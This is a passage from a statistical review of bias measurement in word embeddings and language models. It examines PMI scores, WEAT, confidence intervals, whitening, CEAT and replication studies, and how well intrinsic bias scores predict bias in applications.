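To estimate it, let a be the number of times w occurs near female words and b the number of times it occurs near male words. Let N_A and N_B be the total numbers of words near each list. The estimated score is log [(a/N_A) / (b/N_B)]. Most neighbours of "she" or "he" are not the occupation in question, so a and b are tiny compared with the totals. The ratio of shares is then almost the same as the odds ratio, which divides a by N_A − a instead of N_A, and b by N_B − b. The log odds ratio has a standard error that statistics textbooks give:

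SE = √[1/a + 1/b + 1/(N_A − a) + 1/(N_B − b)] ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

The approximation works because a count of independent rare events has a variance about equal to the count itself. Taking the logarithm divides the standard deviation by the count, so log a has a variance of about a/a² = 1/a, and the variances of log a and log b add up. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Valentini and colleagues add 0.5 to every count.

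For "nurse" on Wikipedia, the score is 1.317 (1.316 in the 2021 version). Since e^1.317 ≈ 3.73, "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male words. The paper doesn't print the counts, so the following ones are invented to match the ratio:

| Invented counts | "Nurse" | All words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near female words | 1,493 | 40 million | 0.0037% |
| Near male words | 1,000 | 100 million | 0.0010% |

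The standard error is √(1/1,493 + 1/1,000) = 0.041. The 95% interval for the score is 1.317 ± 0.080, or 1.237 to 1.397, which corresponds to a ratio between 3.4 and 4.0. In a corpus a hundredth of the size, with counts of 15 and 10, the interval for the ratio would run from 1.7 to 8.3.

A ratio of 3.7 is easier to interpret than a cosine difference, but readers can still misunderstand it. In the invented counts, only 60 percent of the gendered words near "nurse" are female. The ratio is much higher than 60 to 40, or 1.5, because it adjusts for male words being more common in the text overall.

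### Other words or more text

The permutation test treats the list of gendered words as the sample, so its p-value bears on whether the result would hold for other words. The count-based test treats the co-occurrences as the sample, so its p-value bears on whether the result would hold for more text of the same kind. Valentini and colleagues say this is why the p-values differ. They add that the permutation test can't be used when each list has only one word, whereas the counts still give an interval.

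They prefer the count-based test because they regard variation in the text as the kind that matters. But in a large corpus, that test finds even slight differences significant. If an occupation occurs equally often near both lists, up to sampling error, the smallest significant ratio depends only on the count:

| Occurrences near each list | Smallest significant ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 |
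| 10,000 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 |

(The table does not correct for multiple testing and assumes equal totals for the two lists.) Most occupations are therefore significant in 1.2 billion words partly because the corpus is so large. The size of the ratio and its confidence interval are more informative than whether the result is significant.

More text cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of word pairs. Suppose the log ratios for the eight pairs, calculated separately, had a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average would then have a standard error of 0.5/√8 = 0.18 from the choice of pairs, over four times the 0.041 from the counts. Combining the two would widen the interval for "nurse" from 3.4–4.0 to about 2.6–5.3, and doubling the size of Wikipedia would hardly narrow it. The published score pools the counts of all eight words, which hides this variation and gives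 common pronouns more weight than rarer words such as "daughter".

Which uncertainty matters depends on the claim. A claim about what the 2014 Wikipedia contains needs no sampling interval for the ratio, because the counts are complete. A claim about encyclopedic writing in general needs an interval over text, and one about "femaleness" as a concept needs an interval over words as well.

### Why the count interval is too narrow

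The formula for the standard error treats every co-occurrence as an independent event, but co-occurrences in text often depend on each other. In the sentence "She told her sister that she was a nurse", one mention of "nurse" adds four co-occurrences with female words. An article about one nurse may add dozens more. If co-occurrences came in independent clumps of ten, the variance of each count would be ten times as large and the standard error √10, or 3.2, times as large. The interval for "nurse" would then run from 2.9 to 4.8 instead of 3.4 to 4.0. When clumps vary in size, a few long articles can widen the interval much further.

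Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives the variance of a single PMI estimate. His proofs assume independent draws, and he acknowledges the same problem, writing that a more rigorous treatment would have to consider dependence within documents. His simulation tests a different formula from the one he derives, with plus signs on two terms that should have minus signs, and this formula appears to overestimate the standard error. For word pairs that occur together twice as often as chance would predict, the sign changes alone would make the true standard error 0.83 times the predicted one when both words have probability 0.05, and 0.69 times when both have probability 0.1. Fan reports ratios between 0.68 and 0.83 for such positively associated pairs, so the derived formula probably works well when its assumptions hold, but it can't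 correct for clustering within documents.

Resampling whole documents, or whole groups of them, gives a better interval. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a study of changing word frequencies, resamples entire journals with all their abstracts and recalculates the results 1,000 times, because abstracts from the same journal are not independent. The same approach would work for the PMI score, and it takes little computation because only the counts need to be added up again.

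### Associations that direct counts miss

The count-based score includes only words that occur near each other. Embeddings also reflect indirect associations: "nurse" and "she" can get similar vectors because both occur near a third word, even if in different sentences. This can reverse the direction of a score. In the subtitles, "evil" is more likely to occur near male words, but its embedding-based score associates it with female words. Valentini and colleagues see this as an argument for counts, since the source of an embedding-based score is hard to trace.

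Indirect associations are also useful when data are sparse. On Wikipedia, "nurture" has a significant gender association by the count-based test, but its rarer synonym "nourish" does not. An embedding can use the similarity between the two words, whereas the counts treat them as unrelated unless the researcher puts both on the list. The choice of score also depends on whether one is studying texts or models. Valentini and colleagues limit their claims to bias in texts and explicitly exclude bias in models. A program that uses an embedding also uses its indirect associations, so a neutral count-based score does not show that the embedding is unbiased.

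### Which documents are in the corpus

Training an embedding once on one corpus doesn't show how much its scores depend on particular documents. In 2018, Antoniak and Mimno proposed measuring this with a bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing documents at random with replacement, training a new embedding on them and recalculating the similarities. The spread of the results measures how much they depend on the choice of documents. The method takes a lot of computation because every repetition requires training a new embedding.

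In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues developed a faster way to trace a WEAT score to individual documents. They estimated how the GloVe vectors would change if a given document were removed, holding some of the model's parameters fixed so that they could treat each word separately. In tests on a simplified Wikipedia and on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, the method predicted very accurately how removing documents would change the bias. Valentini and colleagues cite the study as evidence that indirect associations contribute substantially to WEAT scores.

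Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could use these estimates to manipulate an embedding's bias by removing selected documents. Removing the same number of documents at random would usually change the score less. A permutation test over words can't detect either effect, because it treats the vectors as fixed.

### Training seeds, algorithms and scoring rules

Two training runs on the same documents can produce different vectors because training starts from random numbers, which are set by a random seed. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings with different seeds for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms, 192 in all. The corpora were two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles, with 137 to 527 million words each. They scored words against 23 gender pairs using three rules: the difference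 in cosine similarity, the dot-product measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, and the balance of male-leaning and female-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours.

They measured agreement between seeds with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all runs agree perfectly and near 0 if the differences are mostly noise. Most words scored above 0.6, which they consider acceptable. With skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, only 0.01 percent of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 percent of the full vocabulary. A reliability of 0.6 still leaves considerable noise in a single run, but by the standard formula for averaged measurements, the mean of five runs would have a reliability of 5 × 0.6/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.88.

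The three scoring rules agreed less well with each other than the seeds did. Across words, their scores had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92, but for individual words the pattern of scores over the 23 gender pairs often differed from rule to rule. Du and colleagues then examined why some words had more reliable scores than others:

| Share of the differences in reliability explained by | Agreement between seeds | Agreement between scoring rules |
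|---|---|---|
| Word properties (and scoring rule, for seeds) | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |

These percentages concern reliability, so the bias itself may still have differed between the three corpora, even though the corpus's shares are low. The algorithm's share also includes differences in settings, because Du and colleagues used the default window sizes, which are 15 words for GloVe and five for skip-gram. With only two algorithms and three corpora, the shares are rough estimates.

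### The choice of gendered words

Researchers can also get different results by choosing different gendered words, as two studies cited by Du and colleagues show. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found that the direction and size of gender bias scores changed easily with the choice of gender pair, and even with the form of the target word, such as its capitalization. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 gender pairs from earlier work, found that the choice of pair could greatly affect the measurements, and asked researchers to document it.

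In their own tests, Du and colleagues found the pairs mostly consistent with each other. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more stable across seeds than plural ones. They also checked whether the eight words in each topic list, such as math, career or family, behaved alike. Most did, but the result could depend on the corpus. The math words consistently behaved alike on a science forum, but on a history forum their consistency was low and varied widely with the algorithm and scoring rule. A list may therefore measure a single concept in one corpus but several in another.

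Researchers commonly drop rare words as a precaution, but this can make a word list less representative. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno and colleagues compared how close Asian and White surnames were to words that describe people as outsiders in twentieth-century American texts. The bias was stronger for the more common Asian surnames. These included "Mao" and "Mohammed", which often refer to historical figures, so the most frequent names were a poor sample of Asian surnames in general.

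### Word frequency as a systematic error

Frequency can also bias the scores directly. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) tested this by shuffling all the words of a corpus and training embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys any real association between words, so the gender scores should no longer vary systematically. The embedding-based scores still depended on word frequency. The PMI-based score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male for common and rare words alike.

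None of the intervals described so far capture this kind of error. Word frequencies stay about the same across new seeds and resampled documents, so each run would reproduce the error and the interval would center on the wrong value. Shuffling the corpus is a practical check, because a score that is just as high after shuffling can't reflect what the text says about gender. In the study of occupations, job titles differ in frequency, and so do the male and female words, so the embedding-based scores may contain some of this error.

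### Uncertainty in the vectors themselves

GloVe-V estimates the error that arises when a word has too few co-occurrences to fix its position precisely. Vallebueno and colleagues compared its standard errors with those of the document bootstrap on 1,600 random word pairs, and neither method consistently gave larger errors. A rare word that many documents use in the same way can have a small bootstrap error, even though its position in each embedding is imprecise. A word that is common in only a few documents can have a large one, because many resamples leave those documents out. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for checking whether results depend on particular documents, and GloVe-V for hypothesis tests on a fixed corpus.

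They also used GloVe-V to compare three WEAT effect sizes. The association of men with careers and women with family was significantly stronger than that of men with math and women with arts (p < 0.001). Its estimate was also higher than that for men with science and women with arts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Papers in this literature often rank biases by effect size, usually without such a test.

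GloVe-V works only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In one relatively small newspaper corpus, only 36 percent of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors, and 96 percent did with 50-dimensional vectors. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, also object that GloVe-V treats the vectors for context words as known exactly. They instead draw many complete sets of skip-gram vectors from a Bayesian posterior, so a researcher can calculate any similarity in each set and see how much it varies.

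To test the method, they simulated data from known vectors and counted how often 90% posterior intervals contained the true co-occurrence probability. Their sampler's intervals did so 89 to 90 percent of the time in every setting. With mean-field variational inference, a popular faster approximation, coverage fell as the data grew, to as low as 79.5 percent with a million observations. A researcher who used this approximation on a large corpus could get intervals that look precise but miss the true value about twice as often as they should.

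The simulation drew each word pair independently, so it couldn't test how the intervals behave when words cluster in documents. The sampler is also computationally demanding. For real text, Yrjänäinen and colleagues used only the 5,000 most common words in speeches from the US Congress, which leaves out many of the rare names and job titles for which the uncertainty is greatest.

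## Contextual models: large effects from tiny differences, and tiny p-values for small effects

Unlike GloVe and word2vec, language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word every time it appears, so "rose" has one vector in a sentence about gardens and another in a sentence about prices. To run WEAT on such a model, a researcher must choose which sentences to put the words in and how to combine the results into one score. The vectors also tend to lie much closer together than GloVe's. An effect size can then be large even though the cosine similarities barely differ. A test can also give a very small p-value for an effect size close to zero.

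### Vectors that point in nearly the same direction

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in nearly the same direction, which makes all cosine similarities high and close together. Ono and colleagues measured it in seven models by drawing 2,000 vectors at random from each and comparing every pair:

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.074 |
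| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| BERT, contrastive version | 0.386 | 0.094 |
| RoBERTa, contrastive version | 0.475 | 0.090 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.068 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

RoBERTa is related to BERT. The contrastive versions had extra training that tends to spread their vectors out. A cosine of 0.997 is an angle of about 4 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for the GloVe average.

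Ono and colleagues got one vector per word from the contextual models by averaging the word's vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences, then ran the ten tests from 2017. In GPT-2, the larger test of European-American and African-American names gave an effect size (d) of 1.24 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Caliskan and colleagues had found 1.41 for the same test in GloVe, so the two results look alike. Cosines between random words in GPT-2 typically differ by only a few thousandths, but d can still be large because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

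### Raw differences in two sizes of GPT-2

Ono and colleagues don't report the raw difference behind the 1.24. *ML-EAT* makes it possible to estimate raw differences for GPT-2, because it lists the four mean similarities that make up each test (X with A, X with B, Y with A and Y with B) and their standard deviations. Its results come from the template "This is ...", completed with each word, in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the largest (1.5 billion). The raw difference is the first mean minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth:

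| Test | d, smallest GPT-2 | Raw difference | d, largest GPT-2 | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Instruments, weapons | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| European-American, African-American names (32 per set) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Male, female names; career, family | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| Mental, physical disease | −1.20 | −0.01 | 1.52 | 0.06 |
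| Young, old people's names | −0.44 | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.02 |

The published means have only two decimals, so each raw difference could be off by as much as 0.02. Even so, the table shows that d is a poor guide to the size of the raw difference. In the largest GPT-2, the career-and-family test has a raw difference of about 0.01 and an effect size of 1.17. For the same test in GloVe, the raw difference is about 0.16, calculated from the means in *ML-EAT*, and the effect size is 1.81. The raw difference is roughly 16 times as large in GloVe, but the effect size is only about one and a half times as large.

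For the names test in the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviations set a tighter limit. Each rounds to 0.01, so it is at most 0.015. The association scores within a set are differences between two averages, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.03. With d = 0.23, the raw difference is at most about 0.007.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the raw difference behind the effect size of 1.24. If the names' cosines vary no more than those of random vectors, which have a standard deviation of 0.003, the difference is at most about 0.01. It is probably much smaller, because a name close to pleasant words in such a crowded space is also close to unpleasant ones, so most of the variation cancels out.

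The two studies also got different values of d, 0.23 and 1.24, for the same names in the same small GPT-2. With 32 names per set, a d of 0.23 has a p-value of about 0.18. The permutation test can't reveal this discrepancy between the studies because it treats the vectors as fixed.

### Whitening

Ono and colleagues are concerned with uneven distortion of the cosines, since squeezing them all evenly into a narrow range would not affect d. When vectors vary far more in a few directions than in the others, those directions dominate every cosine, and they may have little to do with meaning.

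A shared component can hide differences between vectors. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If the average vector in the model is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1.

Whitening subtracts the average vector in this way and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions:

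z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks directions with high variation and stretches those with low variation. Many transformations would equalize the variation. Ono and colleagues chose ZCA whitening, which moves the vectors least on average, and estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 Wikipedia samples per model. After whitening, the mean cosine between random GPT-2 vectors was 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.042.

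To check whether the new cosines reflect meaning better, they used lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and the human ratings rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on the WordSim-353 list and from 0.097 to 0.411 on the SimLex-999 list. BERT and RoBERTa also improved on both lists. The contrastive models showed no significant change on either, and word2vec got slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other.

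### Twelve results lost and ten gained

Running ten tests on seven models gives 70 combinations. With a threshold of p < 0.05, 48 of them kept their significance status after whitening, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The full results show how these divide:

| | Significant after whitening | Not significant after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Significant before | 32 | 12 |
| Not significant before | 10 | 16 |

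Whitening therefore barely changed the number of significant results (44 before, 42 after), but it changed which ones they were. Eight of the 12 losses were in the tests of racial names. (In GloVe and word2vec, the two tests with 16 names per set have identical effect sizes to two decimals, both before and after whitening. Their attribute lists should differ, so the study may have used the same lists for both, in which case there are fewer than 70 distinct combinations.)

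Some of the individual changes were large:

| Model and test | d before | d after | p before | p after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instruments and weapons | −0.87 | 1.05 | 0.9993 | 10⁻⁵ | gained |
| GPT-2, math and arts | −0.58 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.09 | kept |
| GPT-2, names (32 per set) | 1.24 | 0.57 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.011 | kept |
| BERT, names (32 per set) | 0.55 | −0.30 | 0.014 | 0.88 | lost |
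| Contrastive BERT, names (32 per set) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 0.10 | lost |
| Contrastive RoBERTa, instruments and weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.30 | lost |

Whether a result is significant is a poor measure of these changes. The names test stopped being significant in contrastive BERT, where d fell by 0.18, but stayed significant in GPT-2, where d fell by 0.67. The math-and-arts effect in GPT-2 reversed sign, yet neither result was significant. With eight words per set, d has to reach about 0.85 to be significant.

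In the first row, the one-sided p-value of 0.9993 means that the result was extreme in the unexpected direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.001. So before whitening, GPT-2 placed weapons significantly closer to pleasant words than it placed instruments. The study counts this as a non-significant result that became significant, but the effect was significant both times, with opposite signs.

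If a p-value is 0.04 before whitening and 0.06 after, that is no evidence that anything changed. To show a change, researchers have to test the difference between the two effect sizes. Both come from the same words, so they could resample the words, recompute d before and after whitening each time, and see how much the difference varies. Ono and colleagues ran a paired test of this kind for the similarity ratings but not for the WEAT results.

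### Does whitening make the bias scores more accurate?

The similarity ratings support the correction for GPT-2, whose cosines were barely related to human judgement beforehand. But the ratings measure the overall similarity of word pairs, and a transformation can improve those cosines without improving the small differences between names that a bias test depends on.

The two harmless tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, are a more direct check, because a good measure should find both associations in any competent model. Of the 14 results, 10 were significant in the expected direction before whitening and 13 after. Ono and colleagues conclude that the missing associations in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa were probably due to geometric distortion. By the same argument, whitening seems to have damaged contrastive RoBERTa, in which the instruments-and-weapons effect fell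 from 1.47 to 0.15. Its racial-names effects rose, and it isn't clear whether to trust the new values more or less than the originals.

Anisotropy doesn't predict where whitening will matter, either. RoBERTa's mean cosine was 0.954, but only one of its ten results changed status. Three results changed for word2vec, the least anisotropic of the seven models. Ono and colleagues also note that another reference corpus could give a different transformation, and that they didn't vary the small constant they added to keep the calculation stable. They recommend reporting whitened results alongside the originals. That seems right as long as no one knows which results are closer to the truth.

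### Cosine units or standard deviations?

The table of random cosines is the best argument for standardizing. A difference of 0.01 is more than three standard deviations of random cosines in GPT-2 but a twentieth of a standard deviation in GloVe, so raw differences in the two models are on different scales.

But WEAT's d divides by the spread of the tested words' own scores, so any consistent gap looks large, even if it is tiny. *ML-EAT* gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With single words as text, pictures of White people were more strongly associated with pleasant words than pictures of Black people were (d = 1.05). When the words followed the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", the effect reversed (d = −1.20). Both results were significant. But the raw difference calculated from the published means is 0.00 both times, or at most 0.02 in either direction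 after allowing for rounding. A researcher who saw only the effect sizes would conclude that a neutral phrase had reversed a strong bias.

*ML-EAT* also cites social scientists who use raw cosine differences because WEAT's design makes some biases hard to see. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian used these differences in 2022 to study gender biases that are stronger on one side than the other.

Raw differences are easier to interpret against a reference distribution from the same model. A researcher could keep the attribute words, replace the names with many random pairs of word lists of similar length and frequency, and record the raw difference for each pair. If random lists typically differed by 0.001, a difference of 0.004 would stand out, even though it looks negligible on a scale from −1 to 1. The permutation test can't provide this comparison because it only reshuffles the names. The control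 words in Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's reanalysis serve a similar purpose.

Whitening may also make raw differences more comparable between contextual models. After whitening, random cosines had a standard deviation between 0.041 and 0.048 in all five models, so a raw difference of 0.01 is about a quarter of a standard deviation in each. However, Ono and colleagues report only d and p, not raw differences.

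### Combining thousands of contexts

Averaging a word's vectors over 20 sentences discards the variation between sentences. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, proposed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which keeps that variation. They collected sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments. For each of 10,000 samples, they drew one sentence per word at random, took the word's vector from that sentence and calculated WEAT's d. This gave 10,000 effect sizes for the same list of words.

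They then combined the effect sizes with a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to pool clinical trials whose true effects may differ. If dᵢ is the effect size in sample i and N is the number of samples, then

combined effect = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_N d_N) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²_between)

Vᵢ stands for the variance within a sample and σ²_between for the variance of the true effects between samples. The standard error and the two-sided p-value are

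SE = 1 / √(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|combined effect| / SE)]

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

In this type of model, Vᵢ should be the sampling variance of the effect size. Guo and Caliskan use the variance of the association scores, which is in squared cosine units. The substitution probably makes little difference to the p-values, because σ²_between is calculated as the variance in the effect sizes that Vᵢ doesn't account for, so the two add up to roughly the observed variance of the 10,000 effect sizes. If all the Vᵢ are equal, the combined effect is the average of the effect sizes, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N.

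In the BERT test with 16 names per set and the shorter attribute lists, for example, the combined effect was 0.02 and the p-value was below 10⁻⁷. Allowing for rounding, the standard error must have been between about 0.0035 and 0.0056. Multiplying by √10,000 = 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.56 for the individual effect sizes. If these follow a bell curve, about 52 percent of the samples had a positive effect and 48 percent a negative one. The p-value shows that the average effect isn't exactly zero, but the effect in a given set of sentences is almost as likely to be negative as positive.

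Such results are common in the study. With randomly drawn sentences, all 56 combinations of 14 tests and four models were significant at the 5 percent level. In 24 of them the combined effect was below 0.2, Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect, and in 13 it went in the opposite direction to the stereotype. The abstract says that CEAT "finds evidence of all tested biases", but a significance test that nearly every result passes doesn't separate strong biases from negligible ones.

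### More sentences, the same words

The standard error shrinks with the square root of N, the number of samples, which the researcher chooses. Guo and Caliskan ran the tests with both 1,000 and 10,000 samples. In BERT, the science-and-arts test had a combined effect of −0.07 both times, but the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ with 1,000 samples and below 10⁻³⁰ with 10,000. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the ratio of effect to standard error by √10, or about 3.2, which is enough to account for the difference in p-values.

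Five results were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000, and all five had combined effects of only 0.01 or 0.02 in size. (The caption for the smaller run lists GPT-2's two tests on Mexican American women among the five, but the table shows that they were the two on African American women.) For borderline cases, Guo and Caliskan suggest raising N in steps of 500 to get more reliable results. A larger N makes the average more precise, but it also eventually makes any nonzero effect significant. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4, a combined effect of 0.01 becomes significant at about 6,100 samples and one of 0.001 at about 615,000.

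Additional samples also add no names or adjectives. The formula treats the 10,000 effect sizes as independent trials, although they all use the same words. Its p-value therefore can't show whether other words would give the same result, and the study contains evidence that they might not. Another BERT test used the same 32 names as the one with the combined effect of 0.02, but longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and its combined effect was 0.47. The difference of 0.45 is around a hundred times the standard error of the smaller effect.

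Suppose the choice of words adds a standard error of 0.1, which is modest compared with that gap. The combined standard error, including the 0.004 from the sentences, is still 0.1. The p-value for an effect of 0.02 then becomes 0.84, and increasing N to a million would not change it.

The standard error looks too small even as a measure of uncertainty about sentences. Guo and Caliskan ran each test once with fully random sentences and once with a set of sentences that all four models shared. Some effects changed sign between the two runs. In BERT, the science-and-arts effect was −0.07 with the random sentences and 0.17 with the shared ones, each with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. In GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the effect for mental and physical disease went from 0.08 to −0.23, with p-values just as small.

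The spread of the 10,000 effect sizes is more informative than the p-value. Guo and Caliskan plot it for some tests and report that it was widest in GPT-2, which also generally had the smallest combined effects. An average near zero can mean that a model rarely shows a stereotype, or that it shows strong associations in opposite directions in different contexts.

Other researchers have since adopted the method. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) uses the combined effect size on the career-and-family test, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses the official code with its default of N = 10,000 samples. Keeping N fixed lets readers compare p-values between studies, but a debiasing method could still leave a trivial effect that is highly statistically significant.

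### How implementation choices move the scores

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran four bias detection methods for contextual models and varied the choices behind them. They found that one influential result came from a coding error. The original program for testing sentence vectors had retrieved character vectors instead of word vectors from ELMo, an early contextual model. Correcting this raised the effect size for career and family from −0.38 to 1.38. A second research team had built its program on the same code, and the correction changed its effect size from −0.10 to 1.41. Before the correction, the two teams' results had looked like independent evidence that ELMo lacked this stereotype.

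Other differences came from legitimate choices. Vectors for whole sentences gave smaller effects and fewer significant results than vectors for single words. In the models that adapt most to context, short templates such as "This is ..." gave larger effects on average than Reddit comments, but the Reddit comments produced more significant results. Names worked better than group terms for racial bias, while either worked for gender bias.

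Husse and Spitz also tested a score from Kurita and colleagues that uses BERT's predicted probabilities for a missing word instead of cosines. On flowers and insects, the effect size was 0.09 with the full word lists, 0.17 with only the words in BERT's vocabulary, and 0.41 when "flower", "flowers", "insect" and "insects" replaced all the species. Kurita and colleagues had reported 0.87. With nouns instead of adjectives as the attributes, the effect size for those four words was 0.63.

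Across eight bias tests in BERT, scores from word vectors and scores from sentence vectors correlated at −0.44, although the two methods differ only in which vector they take from the template. With eight tests, the 95% interval runs from about −0.87 to 0.38, so the scores may be unrelated rather than negatively correlated. In ELMo the correlation was 0.84.

CEAT came closest to its published results, and Husse and Spitz attribute the minor differences to the random choice of Reddit comments. But in GPT-2 the combined effect for career and family was 0.34 in the original and 0.03 in the replication. Either the random choice of sentences caused that gap, in which case the standard error of a few thousandths is far too small, or some unreported detail of the procedure affects the result more than the stereotype being measured does.

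The larger test of racial names in GPT-2 appears in all four studies, with these effect sizes:

| Study | Vectors | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | names, averaged over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences | 1.24 |
| Ono and colleagues | the same, after whitening | 0.57 |
| *ML-EAT* | one template | 0.23 |
| Husse and Spitz | templates, vector of the name | 1.24 |
| Husse and Spitz | templates, vector of the sentence | 0.38 |
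| Husse and Spitz | CEAT | 0.25 |
| Guo and Caliskan | CEAT, random sentences | −0.19 |
| Guo and Caliskan | CEAT, sentences shared by all models | 0.09 |

With 32 names per set, the permutation test implies a standard error of about 0.25 for a single d, while CEAT's formula implies one below 0.01. The eight results have a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is only a rough guide, because the results don't come from a random sample of possible procedures, but it suggests that the choice of procedure adds more uncertainty than either standard error includes.

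## From embedding scores to claims about language models

Researchers usually measure bias in embeddings because they expect programs that use biased vectors to treat people unfairly. Intrinsic scores are calculated from the vectors alone, and extrinsic scores are calculated from what a finished program does. Whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the words, the task and the program. Tests of a chatbot's answers don't rely on this prediction, but they can produce the same misleading p-values and effect sizes as WEAT.

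### Embedding scores and the programs that use them

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test of whether embedding bias scores correlate with bias in applications. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, and knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer.

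They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. They then made each embedding more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving selected vectors closer together or further apart. After each change they recalculated WEAT and measured the bias of a program that used the embedding.

Some of the programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Others did coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test for these was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A program fails if it is more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job.

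Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications that held in all conditions. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias for word2vec but none for fastText. It had no overall relationship with bias in English hate speech detection. For recall, the share of hate speech that a program catches, the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had edited the text. They advise other researchers to test applications for bias directly.

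Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of score had measured different biases, because the WEAT lists covered school subjects, careers and family, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings per setting and added WEAT lists taken from the test data, such as the WinoBias job titles. The table gives the range of rank correlations over both embedding methods and three accuracy measures.

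| Bias of the program | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With 45 embeddings, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.29 to 0.29, so the low values are compatible with weak correlations in either direction. The high values are clearly real, but they come from a favourable setting, because Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the same word lists. In the matched condition they pushed job titles towards "he" or "she", which changes WEAT and also gives the coreference program a different cue. The correlation might be lower among embeddings not altered in this way.

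Even there, the coreference programs were still biased at a WEAT score of 0, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar dependence on the data for another intrinsic score. That score had correlated strongly with program bias when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but there was almost no correlation when they calculated the intrinsic score on WinoBias (r² = 0.025).

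### Words about a group and words by a group

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that we should not expect a close link between bias scores and fairness. They define fairness as a program working equally well for different groups of users. A bias score concerns the words that refer to a group, and members of that group do not necessarily use those words more than other people do.

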